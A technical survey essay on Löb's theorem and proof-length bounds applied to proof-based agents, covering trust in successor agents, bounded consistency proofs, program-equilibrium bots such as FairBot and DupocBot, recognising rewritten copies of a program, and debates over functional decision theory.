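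*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) therefore requires an informal mathematical proof of consistency as well as its formalisation in PA. Artemov answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that the usual approach also needs an informal judgement, since it excludes Rosser's version. This is a fair point about the meaning of "consistency", but it doesn't help an agent that can check only the formal part. Artemov's construction doesn't solve the problem either. The 2024 paper extends it to every theory that contains PA, and its formal steps work even for the inconsistent theory PA + 0 = 1. Artemov acknowledges there that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

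Gadsby shows that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves that if T is consistent, so is W. This is a tautology when W is T. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus its usual consistency sentence, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed, but it has one for some other theories stronger than PA. Selector proofs are therefore useful for showing that one theory is consistent relative to another.

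Chow (2019), writing on the same mailing list in *Forward*, questioned whether the approach was new, though he had not worked through the construction. He compared it with Detlefsen's earlier argument that the usual consistency sentence does not settle whether a theory can prove its own consistency.

### Checking proofs and trusting successors

These results do not remove the Löbian obstacle, although Artemov (2026) claims that they remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. An agent with a selector proof has shown that, for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of ⊥. To infer that no x is a proof of ⊥, the agent has to assume that what PA proves about each x is true, which is the kind of trust it was trying to justify. By a lemma of Gadsby's that Artemov cites, PA could make this inference if all the selector's proofs used axioms from one finite part of PA. But then PA would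 prove its usual consistency sentence, so no selector can work this way.

The agent can still trust particular proofs. For any specific number p and sentence A, PA proves "if p is the code of a proof of A, then A". This is because if p is such a code, PA proves A, and if not, PA proves that it isn't. A successor could therefore send each proof to the agent before acting on it. The agent would check the proof and then prove b → G itself, without assuming that PA is consistent. This works for any goal, but the successor cannot act until the agent has checked its proof.

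Another approach is to restrict the environment. Benya Fallenstein and Soares showed that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove certain basic facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on this result by showing that causal graphs with a particular structure are suitable environments.

*Understanding Trust* points out that a desirable property does not generally persist by itself from one agent to the next, and that every other property used in such an argument must persist too. For an agent built on one of Willard's theories, these properties would include the proof calculus, so the argument might not cover a successor that had the same goal and axioms but used a faster method of proof.

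## How does the encoding change the length of the proofs an agent needs?

A running agent has to stop searching for proofs at some point and act, so it searches only for proofs of at most k symbols, where k is its proof budget. The choice of numerals, the encoding of proofs and the proof calculus all affect proof length, sometimes by a constant factor and sometimes exponentially. A bounded version of Löb's theorem holds as long as numerals stay short and checking proofs takes reasonably little computation. Proving that a search has failed is harder. If two agents have the same budget, a constant-factor difference in proof length can determine whether they cooperate.

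### The cost of naming a program

A proof contains the sentence it proves, and a sentence about a program contains a name for that program. The agent's budget for proof length must therefore be at least the length of that name.

As described earlier, one numbering by Grabmayr and Visser lists strings over 17 symbols by length. There are 1 + 17 + … + 17ᴸ⁻¹ = (17ᴸ − 1)/16 strings with fewer than L symbols, so the code of a string with L symbols is at least this number. The standard numeral for n has n + 1 symbols, so its code is at least (17ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/16. For n = 3, this bound is already 5,220.

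The efficient numeral for n has 7 or 8 symbols for each binary digit of n (the digits here are 1 and 2), plus one for the 0 at the end. If n has d digits, the numeral has at most 8d + 1 symbols, and its code is below (17⁸ᵈ⁺² − 1)/16. Since 17 is less than 2⁵ and 2ᵈ is at most n + 1, the code is below 64(n + 1)⁴⁰, the bound given earlier.

A program of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters long. If we read its bits as a binary number that begins with 1, the program's code n lies between 2⁹⁹⁹ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

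| | Standard numeral for n | Efficient numeral for n |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the numeral | more than 5 × 10³⁰⁰ | between 6,994 and 7,993 |
| Binary digits in the numeral's own code | more than 2 × 10³⁰¹ | at most 40,006 |

A proof about proofs has to contain names for sentences that themselves contain names of other sentences. In this numbering, the efficient numeral for a string's code is about 30 times as long as the string, so each level of quotation multiplies the length by about 30. With standard numerals, the length after each level is exponential in the length before it.

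An agent's code causes another problem because it contains the budget k. If a sentence about the agent writes k as a standard numeral, the numeral alone has k + 1 symbols, so no proof of the sentence fits the budget. Raising the budget doesn't help, because the numeral grows with it. In binary notation, k has only about log₂ k digits, which leaves most of the budget for the rest of the proof when k is large. Pudlák rejects standard numerals for a similar reason in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998).

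### Löb's theorem with a budget

Write □[n]A for "A has a proof with at most n symbols". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for this predicate. The proof system, S, might be an extension of PA. Critch makes three assumptions about it:

- S can represent every computable function.
- S can write any number k with O(log k) symbols, which means at most a constant times log k.
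- Proofs in S can define abbreviations and expand them later.

The theorem also uses a function E that bounds the length of the proofs needed to check other proofs. If A has a proof with at most n symbols, then □[n]A has a proof with at most E(n) symbols, and S can prove this. This condition is the third Löb condition, L3, with bounds on proof length added.

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. The theorem is that if S proves □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for all k, then S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

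Critch applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The program DupocBot(k), which Critch calls FairBot, reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

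Suppose DupocBot(k) plays against a copy of itself, and let p(k) be the sentence that it cooperates. If p(k) has a proof with at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so S proves □[k]p(k) → p(k). By the theorem with f(k) = k, S proves p(k) for all large k. The proof for any particular k consists of a fixed proof plus O(log k) symbols, so once k is large enough, it fits within k symbols and both copies find a proof.

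### Where the proof needs short numerals and cheap checking

The proof follows the unbounded version but keeps track of lengths. Choose functions g and h such that g(k) grows faster than log k, h(k) grows faster than E(g(k)), and f(k) grows faster than h(k). S can then carry out the following argument:

1. A diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable supplies a formula B(k) such that, for all k, B(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]B(k) → p(k)). A single proof covers every k.
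2. **Short numerals.** Putting a particular k into that proof adds only O(log k) symbols. The left-to-right half of step 1 therefore has a proof of this length for each k.
3. **Cheap checking.** Suppose that B(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols. Then □[g(k)]B(k) has a proof with at most E(g(k)) symbols, which is less than h(k) for large k.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k) with at most g(k) + h(k) + O(log k) symbols. For large k, this is less than f(k), so □[f(k)]p(k) holds.
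5. By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) follows.
6. Steps 3 to 5 show that □[g(k)]B(k) → p(k) for all large k. By step 1, this is equivalent to B(k), so S has a single proof of B(k) for all large k.
7. **Short numerals.** Each particular B(k) therefore has a proof with O(log k) symbols, which is less than g(k) for large k. So □[g(k)]B(k) holds.
8. Steps 6 and 7 give p(k).

With standard numerals, steps 2 and 7 would each need more than k symbols. Then g(k) would have to exceed k, and f(k) would have to be even larger, so the theorem would not cover an agent that searches up to length k. Inefficient checking has the same effect. If E(n) were 2ⁿ, then E(c log₂ k) would be kᶜ, which exceeds k whenever c is greater than 1. In step 4, the abbreviations keep the number of symbols added by joining two proofs constant, however long the formulas are.

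Critch expects E to be roughly linear for well-designed, practical theorem provers. Some encodings have a size proportional to the length of the proof, and if each line records which earlier lines it uses, checking the proof mostly means comparing strings. Critch does not prove this estimate for a particular system.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound for a specific system S, which is PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". S uses binary numerals and no abbreviations. If a sentence has a proof with n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. The proof assistant Lean checked all 159,000 lines of the development, about 96,000 of which are for this bound.

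A polynomial is enough because step 3 applies E only to very short proofs. If g(k) is a little larger than log k, then E(g(k)) is a little larger than (log k)¹⁶, and k eventually outgrows any fixed power of log k. But k may have to be very large first. If we ignore constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k is about 3 × 10³². The theorem does not give the real threshold, which may be much lower because 16 is only an upper bound on the degree. Duclaux and colleagues note that running such searches would be impractical, so they prove what the programs do instead of running them.

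### Why failure costs more than success

S can prove that a search succeeded by writing down the proof it found and checking it, but to prove that a search failed, S has to rule out every proof with at most k symbols. Checking the candidates one by one would take a proof whose length is exponential in k, since there are 17ᵏ strings of length k over an alphabet of 17 symbols. There may be a shorter argument, but it doesn't always fit within the search's own limit of k symbols.

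Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let A be the sentence "AntiBot defects against itself", and assume that S proves only true sentences.

1. Suppose that A has a proof with at most k symbols. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so A is false, although S has proved it. This is impossible.
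2. So A has no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects. This makes A true.
3. Suppose that whenever a search with budget k failed, S could prove within k symbols that the program takes its default action. For AntiBot, the default is to defect, so A would have a proof with at most k symbols, which contradicts step 2.

S proves A, because checking all the candidates is a finite task, but every proof has more than k symbols. A is in effect a bounded Gödel sentence, which states that it has no proof within a certain length.

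In general, the length of a proof that a sentence has no short proof is closely related to consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction". A proof of a contradiction can be extended to a proof of any sentence in a few more lines. So if S proves that some sentence has no proof with at most k symbols, it can also prove Con(n) for an n slightly below k.

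The converse holds for sentences that S can refute quickly. Joining a proof of such a sentence to its refutation would produce a contradiction, so if there is no contradiction up to a length slightly above k, the sentence has no proof with at most k symbols. The shortest proof that a search up to length k fails for such a sentence is therefore almost exactly as long as the shortest proof of Con(k).

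### How long is a proof of Con(n)?

With binary numerals, the sentence Con(n) has O(log n) symbols, and PA proves it for every n if PA is consistent. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether these proofs can have length polynomial in n. Friedman had shown that they need at least nᵉ symbols for some constant e > 0.

The lower bound comes from a bounded version of Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be a diagonal sentence that states "I have no proof with at most n symbols". Like AntiBot's sentence, it is true, and all its proofs have more than n symbols. If δ(n) had a proof with at most n symbols, checking that proof, which would take about E(n) symbols, would lead to a contradiction. S can formalize this argument, so it has a short proof that Con(m) implies δ(n), where m is roughly proportional to E(n). Any proof of Con(m) must therefore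 have nearly n symbols or more.

The work needed to check proofs thus affects this result as well as Löb's theorem, and less work gives a higher lower bound. If E is linear, a proof of Con(n) needs a number of symbols roughly proportional to n. The bound of degree 16 guarantees only that the proof needs at least about the sixteenth root of n symbols, which is 100 when n is 10³².

In 1986 Pudlák answered Friedman's question by finding proofs of polynomial length. The method works for PA, the standard axioms of set theory, and finitely axiomatised theories that are sequential, meaning they can encode all finite sequences of their objects. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and the theory can define truth for these. The theory proves that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, then proves, for each size up to n in turn, that every formula in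 a proof of that size is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof of size up to n ends in 0 = 1.

Pudlák improved both bounds in 1987 for a calculus with an additional rule, the C-rule, which introduces a name for an object once a proof shows that the object exists.

| Theory that proves Con(n) | Every proof has at least | Some proof has at most |
|---|---|---|
| PA, in an ordinary calculus | nᵉ symbols | a polynomial in n |
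| A finitely axiomatised sequential theory, with the C-rule | a constant times n/(log n)² | a constant times n |
| PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" | about log n | about log n |

In the first and third rows, Con(n) is about PA, and in the second row it is about the theory itself. In the third row, the proof only has to substitute n into the new axiom. Gödel's second theorem follows from comparing the first and third rows, because if PA proved its own consistency, it would have proofs of Con(n) with about log n symbols, fewer than the lower bound allows. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) makes this argument and still gives nᵉ and a polynomial as the general bounds.

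An agent can construct these proofs directly instead of searching for them. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a program that constructs a proof of Con(n) in time polynomial in n, and a very weak theory can prove that the construction works for every n. This resembles Artemov's selector proofs, except that each sentence covers all proofs up to a given length instead of a single proof.

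### A longer list of axioms for the same theory

The description of the axioms can also affect proof length, even when the theorems stay the same. Pudlák gives an example that depends on the conjecture that for every theory S there is a theory T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is consistent up to length n.

Given such an S and T, we add to S, for each number N, an axiom stating that N is not the code of a contradiction in T. S could already prove each of these axioms by checking N, so adding them produces no new theorems. But S with the added axioms has no polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency.

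To see why, suppose T had a contradiction with n symbols. Its code would make one of the new axioms false, and S could verify this with a proof of polynomial length, so the longer list would contain a fairly short contradiction. A proof that the longer list is consistent up to some length therefore yields a proof that T is consistent up to a smaller length. If the first proof had polynomial length, the second would too, because S can replace every new axiom the proof uses with a short check. This would contradict the choice of T.

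### When a constant factor decides the outcome

Some games between programs depend on the exact length of a proof of Con(k). CupodBot(k), the mirror image of DupocBot(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues also consider CupodTrollBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly the code of CupodBot(k).

When CupodTrollBot(k) plays DupocBot(k), the hypothesis is false, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates for every k. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Since CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own search with budget k fails, DupocBot has to prove that failure within the same budget. If a proof that short exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot still cooperates.

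S can quickly refute the claim that the two codes are identical, so the certificate is about as long as a proof of Con(k). More precisely, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot finds a certificate, then S proves Con(k − O(log k)) in at most k + O((log k)²) symbols. The small corrections come mainly from writing out k. Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether such proofs exist.

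Pudlák's results don't settle whether the proof has fewer than n symbols. The lower bounds nᵉ and n/(log n)² both allow it, but the polynomial upper bound for PA may be far above n. The linear upper bound is closer, but it applies to finitely axiomatised theories, which PA is not. Even a linear bound for PA would not be enough if it allowed proofs with 10n symbols. DupocBot could find a certificate with k/2 symbols, which would lead to mutual cooperation, but not one with 2k symbols.

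Researchers in proof complexity usually ignore differences of this size. As Pudlák notes, the common calculi can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in length. Calculi without modus ponens or a similar rule are an exception and can need enormously longer proofs. A polynomial increase is harmless when DupocBot plays itself, because the proof it needs has only O(log k) symbols. When it plays CupodTrollBot, the same increase could change the outcome, because a new rule or a different way of counting symbols may shorten some proofs more than others, and the certificate may then fit under one encoding but not another. Doubling every length would make no difference, since the search and the certificate would both double.

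Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself, for large k. They proved the outcome of 69, and the other nine depend on bounded consistency. Four of those nine involve DupocBot, and five involve CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

In one of the nine matchups, DupocBot plays DBot, which runs its opponent against a program that always defects and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against a constant defector, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove this, DupocBot has to certify that one of its own searches fails. When CupodBot plays CIMCIC, two certificates determine whether both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates. For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no certificate fits the budget, and repeat the analysis with the opposite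 assumption.

### Unequal budgets and unequal theories

Known bounds determine the outcome if the budgets are far enough apart. Suppose CupodTrollBot has budget k and DupocBot has budget m. If m is well below kᵉ, no certificate fits in DupocBot's budget, so it defects. If m is above a suitable polynomial in k, Pudlák's construction for PA, which should carry over to S, provides a certificate that fits, and both cooperate. A designer can therefore make DupocBot cooperate by giving it a much larger budget than its opponent. This doesn't help when two agents each have to certify that the other's search fails, because only one of them can have the larger budget.

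A stronger theory has a similar effect. If DupocBot searches for proofs in S plus the axiom "S is consistent", while CupodTrollBot still uses S, the certificate's length in symbols can be just a small power of log k. Again, only one agent can have this advantage. If two theories each proved the other consistent, each would also prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem both would be inconsistent.

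The agent with the weaker theory may then be unable to certify its opponent's failed searches within any polynomial budget. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is consistent up to length n. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP. Some stronger theories don't cause this problem. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus a weakened consistency axiom, even though PA cannot prove that axiom.

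## Can an agent recognise a copy of itself that is written differently?

An agent can recognise a copy that differs from it in limited, known ways, such as variable names, layout or translation by a particular compiler. But any test that always gives an answer will either miss some copies or accept some programs that behave differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, an agent that misses a copy loses the benefits of cooperation, and one that accepts a different program as a copy may cooperate with a defector.

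### Cooperating with an exact copy

In the version of the game that Duclaux and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before it chooses. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proposes a program that cooperates if the two source codes are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching, because any other text makes the opponent defect and leaves the player who switched with at most 0 instead of 2.

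The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace it to McAfee and Howard. Howard (1988) wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" if its input is its own text and "Different Program" otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call the cooperating version CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it.

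Tennenholtz's language has a built-in name for a program's own text. In Python, CliqueBot can rebuild its text with the construction from the recursion theorem. If the variable `opp` holds the opponent's source, the program is:

```
a = "me = 'a = ' + repr(a) + '\\n' + a\nprint('C' if opp == me else 'D')"
me = 'a = ' + repr(a) + '\n' + a
print('C' if opp == me else 'D')
```

This is the earlier program that printed its own length, with a new task.

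Tennenholtz extends the method to other games and to more players. All players submit the same text, and each program receives the number of the player it acts for, so identical programs can take different actions. If one player's text differs, the others choose the actions that keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Any achievable outcome can therefore be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as this punishment would.

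### Renaming one variable

Suppose a programmer renames `me` to `my` everywhere in CliqueBot, including inside the string. The new version differs from the original in four characters. Each version still cooperates with exact copies of itself, but when the two versions meet, both find a mismatch and defect.

The renamed program does worse if an editing tool changes the variable but not the string. It then rebuilds the original's text instead of its own, so it cooperates with the original. The original defects, and the renamed program gets −1.

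Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) report in *Program equilibrium* that Howard noticed that even a few added spaces would have the same effect as the full renaming. Barasz and colleagues note that two CliqueBots written with different Gödel numberings would defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". A designer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable source codes, but would have to choose them in advance and make sure each one cooperates in return.

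Renaming also changes what CliqueBot computes. The original outputs C only when it receives the original text, and the fully renamed version outputs C only when it receives the renamed text. Even a perfect test of behaviour would therefore classify them as different programs. To cooperate with rewritten copies, an agent needs a looser test in its own code.

Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that cooperates with its "kin", where kinship is an equivalence relation that a program can decide. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that cooperates with x exactly when x is kin to e. Since e is kin to itself, it cooperates with itself. If kin always compute the same function, e is also safe, because any x it cooperates with acts as e does and so cooperates with e. All of e's kin then cooperate with one another too. The tests below use different definitions of kinship.

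| Test | What it recognises | What it misses | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Exact copies | Every rewritten copy | Nothing |
| Identical text after normalising | Copies with new names or layout | Copies with reordered or rewritten steps | Programs with the same normal form behave alike |
| Translation by a known compiler | That compiler's translations | Most other translations | The compiler is correct |
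| Provably equal behaviour | Any copy with a short enough proof | Copies without such a proof | Equal behaviour, again for each opponent |

### Ignoring names and layout

An agent can parse both programs into trees, replace variable names with numbers in order of first appearance, and compare the results. This removes differences in names, spacing and comments, but it doesn't recognise a copy that has two independent lines in a different order or 2 in place of 1 + 1.

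Programs with the same normal form may still behave differently if they can read their own text. For example, a program that prints its own length prints a different number if someone gives one of its variables a longer name. The agent avoids this problem if it always normalises its text before using it.

Self-reference causes another difficulty, because a normaliser treats strings as data and leaves any code inside them unchanged. If the Python program above normalises both texts before comparing them, it recognises the version made by the editing tool, which has the same string, and the two cooperate. But it rejects the version in which the programmer also renamed the variable inside the string. An agent that gets its text from a reflection API doesn't contain such a string, so it avoids this difficulty.

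### Translating with a known compiler

To recognise a copy in another language, an agent can use a compiler and accept any opponent whose text is either the agent's own source or the compiler's translation of it. If the compiler is correct, the translated agent computes the same function and so accepts the same two texts, and the original and the translation cooperate. An agent can also compile its own source and its opponent's into a common language and compare the results. This ignores any differences that the compiler removes, such as the difference between 1 + 1 and 2 if the compiler works out sums in advance.

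A copy translated by hand or by a different version of the compiler would usually fail the test. Rogers's isomorphism theorem guarantees a computable one-to-one translation between ordinary languages, but there are many such translations, and the agent has to know which one produced the copy.

The agent cannot accept the output of every correct compiler as a copy of itself. Suppose a program q computes the same function as the agent. A correct compiler remains correct if we add a special case that outputs q when the input is the agent's source. Every program that behaves like the agent is therefore a translation of it under some correct compiler, so accepting all such translations would require a general test for whether a program behaves like the agent.

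### Proving that two programs behave alike

Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether an opponent computes the same function as the agent. It states that no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether the program has a given property, if the property depends only on the function the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. Computing the same function as a particular agent is such a property, so the problem is undecidable even if the agent stays fixed and only the opponent varies.

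The recursion theorem gives a short proof that no test can correctly tell, for every opponent, whether it behaves the same as the agent. Suppose that the agent cooperates with itself and that a test T always answers "same" or "different" about an opponent. Some opponent obtains its own code, runs T on it and makes the answer wrong. If T answers "same", the opponent always defects. If T answers "different", the opponent does whatever the agent would do. This opponent halts whenever the agent does, so the proof still holds when all programs in the game must halt.

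Restricting the language can allow agents to cooperate without identical text. Van der Hoek and colleagues replace programs with finite decision trees whose branches depend on what the other players do, so agents can cooperate using strategies like "I cooperate if the other player does". But deciding whether a set of strategies has any consistent outcome is NP-complete, and Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several consistent outcomes or none.

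In a general-purpose language, an agent can search for a proof that it and its opponent compute the same function, and cooperate only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true sentences, the agent never cooperates with a program that behaves differently. It can recognise a copy that has reordered lines or uses a faster algorithm, provided there is a proof of equivalence within its budget.

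A renamed copy is harder to handle than it seems. Let e be an agent of this kind and e′ its renamed copy, which looks for programs equivalent to e′. Whether e and e′ compute the same function depends on what each can prove. If their searches are unbounded, Löb's theorem settles the matter:

1. Let E be the sentence "e and e′ compute the same function", and suppose that E is provable.
2. Any opponent that is provably equivalent to e is then provably equivalent to e′, and vice versa.
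3. So e and e′ accept the same opponents, which makes E true.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem it proves E, and the two agents cooperate.

The third step can fail when the budget is finite. A proof that some opponent is equivalent to e may just fit the budget, while the proof for e′ is a few symbols too long. One such opponent makes E false, and then e and e′ defect against each other.

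Agents can avoid the problem of recognising a differently written copy by requiring less than full equivalence. FairBot and DupocBot need only a proof that the opponent will cooperate with them. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run their opponents' code. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act the same.

### Partial information about eight programs

An agent may know something about its opponent without having its source code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with a library of eight programs. DupocBot, CupodBot and DBot appeared earlier, and CooperateBot and DefectBot always take the same action. The other three simulate their opponents:

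- TitForTatBot does what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its own opponent.

Each program receives a probability distribution over the library that gives more weight to programs close to the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues compared two measures of distance. The syntactic distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents in the library against which the two programs act differently. For example, CooperateBot and DefectBot differ in one symbol of source code but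 act differently against all eight opponents.

To put both kinds of information on one scale, Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so

t = 1 − H/3,

where H is the average number of bits still missing after a program receives a signal drawn from the distribution. At t = 0.5, for instance, 1.5 bits are missing. Each program also has a caution level α. It cooperates if the distribution assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate.

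The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. At or above these thresholds, every population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural information, where they cycled and mutual cooperation occurred about 20% of the time. These results assume that certificates of failed searches do not fit the proof budget. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single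 threshold.

Syntactic information supports cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural information for caution levels up to 0.7, and the reverse is true at 0.8 and 0.9. At equal transparency, the two remove the same amount of uncertainty on average, but they may distinguish different pairs of programs. The experiment doesn't measure how well agents recognise rewritten copies, because it includes only one written version of each program. Restructuring DupocBot's code could change its syntactic distances but not its behavioural ones.

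Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit on what players can achieve with partial information about each other's programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants. Then equilibria in which players don't randomise have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

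### Do two calculators run the same algorithm?

These tests compare programs in known languages. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the idea of a shared algorithm to any agent, including people. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain that all instances of a function change together in the hypothetical cases such an agent considers. The agent therefore cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with another agent that runs the same algorithm.

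MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill's example is an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning on the foreign calculator, that calculator runs a different algorithm, which computes the negative of each answer. If the sign marks positive numbers on the foreign calculator, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that the choice between these readings is arbitrary and that functional decision theory's advice is therefore indeterminate.

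One commenter on the essay replies that the calculators are isomorphic, which is enough for the theory. The commenter's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor's simulation of the agent answers in French, the agent can still compare the outcome when it says "one box" and the simulation says "une boîte" with the outcome when they say "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". The problem determines which outputs correspond.

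This is a good reply for the calculators, because whenever the ordinary one shows 5, the foreign one shows −5, so the two displays vary together whatever the minus sign means. The objection is also weak for games between programs, where the rules specify the language and which output counts as cooperation.

The objection is stronger for physical processes in general. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a process can run many algorithms at once, because its states can be matched to an algorithm's states in many ways. Part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with the agent's choice. Allowing only simple matches, such as reversing a sign, would exclude many of these cases, much as relying on a known compiler excludes compilers with special cases. But the theory would have to specify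 which matches count.

Abram Demski, who defends the theory in the comments on MacAskill's essay, agrees that it needs an account without such accidental matches. Demski suggests that the dependence between algorithms could be partly subjective, like a Bayesian's initial probabilities, but concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse. Demski also thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computations are running.

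Functional decision theory also has to explain what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which is logically impossible. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they lack a full account of such conditionals. Demski also regards this as a serious challenge, but points to simplified models based on provability logic in which an agent's possible choices are well defined.

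## Does proof-based cooperation depend on how programs and actions are encoded?

Two agents that act on proofs about each other can cooperate even if they have different source code and use different Gödel numberings. If their searches are unbounded and the Löb conditions hold, the outcome depends only on what each agent tries to prove. If the searches are bounded, the encoding matters more. The known proof of how DupocBot plays against its mirror image, CupodBot, works only because the proof system does not specify which action is 0 and which is 1.

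### Two separately written FairBots

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program that searched for such a proof without a bound would never halt if there were none, so Barasz and colleagues define their agents as arithmetical formulas instead of programs. An agent X is a formula with one free variable, and X cooperates with Y if X is true of Y's code. The diagonal lemma lets FairBot's formula refer to its own code, as the recursion theorem lets a program do.

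Take two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of A ∧ B yields proofs of A and of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both cooperate.

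Mutual defection may seem just as consistent, but FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one.

The argument also works if the two agents use different computable numberings. Let □₁ and □₂ be their provability predicates, so that PA proves □₁B → A and □₂A → B. Let □C mean □₁C ∧ □₂C. The combined predicate satisfies L1 and L2 because both parts do. It satisfies L3 if PA also proves □₁C → □₂□₁C and □₂C → □₁□₂C, which it does for ordinary provability predicates because they are Σ₁. A computable translation between the numberings lets us construct the diagonal sentence. □(A ∧ B) implies □₁B and □₂A, so it implies A ∧ B. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

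According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories, as long as both theories prove everything that some common theory proves, Löb's theorem holds for the common theory, and the common theory can carry out the argument for cooperation. A FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" therefore cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". But the first FairBot is unsafe. If its opponent cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, the FairBot proves that the opponent will cooperate and so cooperates itself, but the opponent defects. No opponent can exploit a FairBot that uses PA, because PA proves only true sentences.

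### Modal agents and fixed points

The argument for FairBot uses □ as a logical symbol, without reference to how it is written in arithmetic. The provability logic GL makes this precise by adding □ to propositional logic, with L1, L2 and Löb's theorem as its principles. L3 follows from these. If we replace the letters in a theorem of GL with arithmetical sentences, and □ with a provability predicate that satisfies the Löb conditions, we get a theorem of PA.

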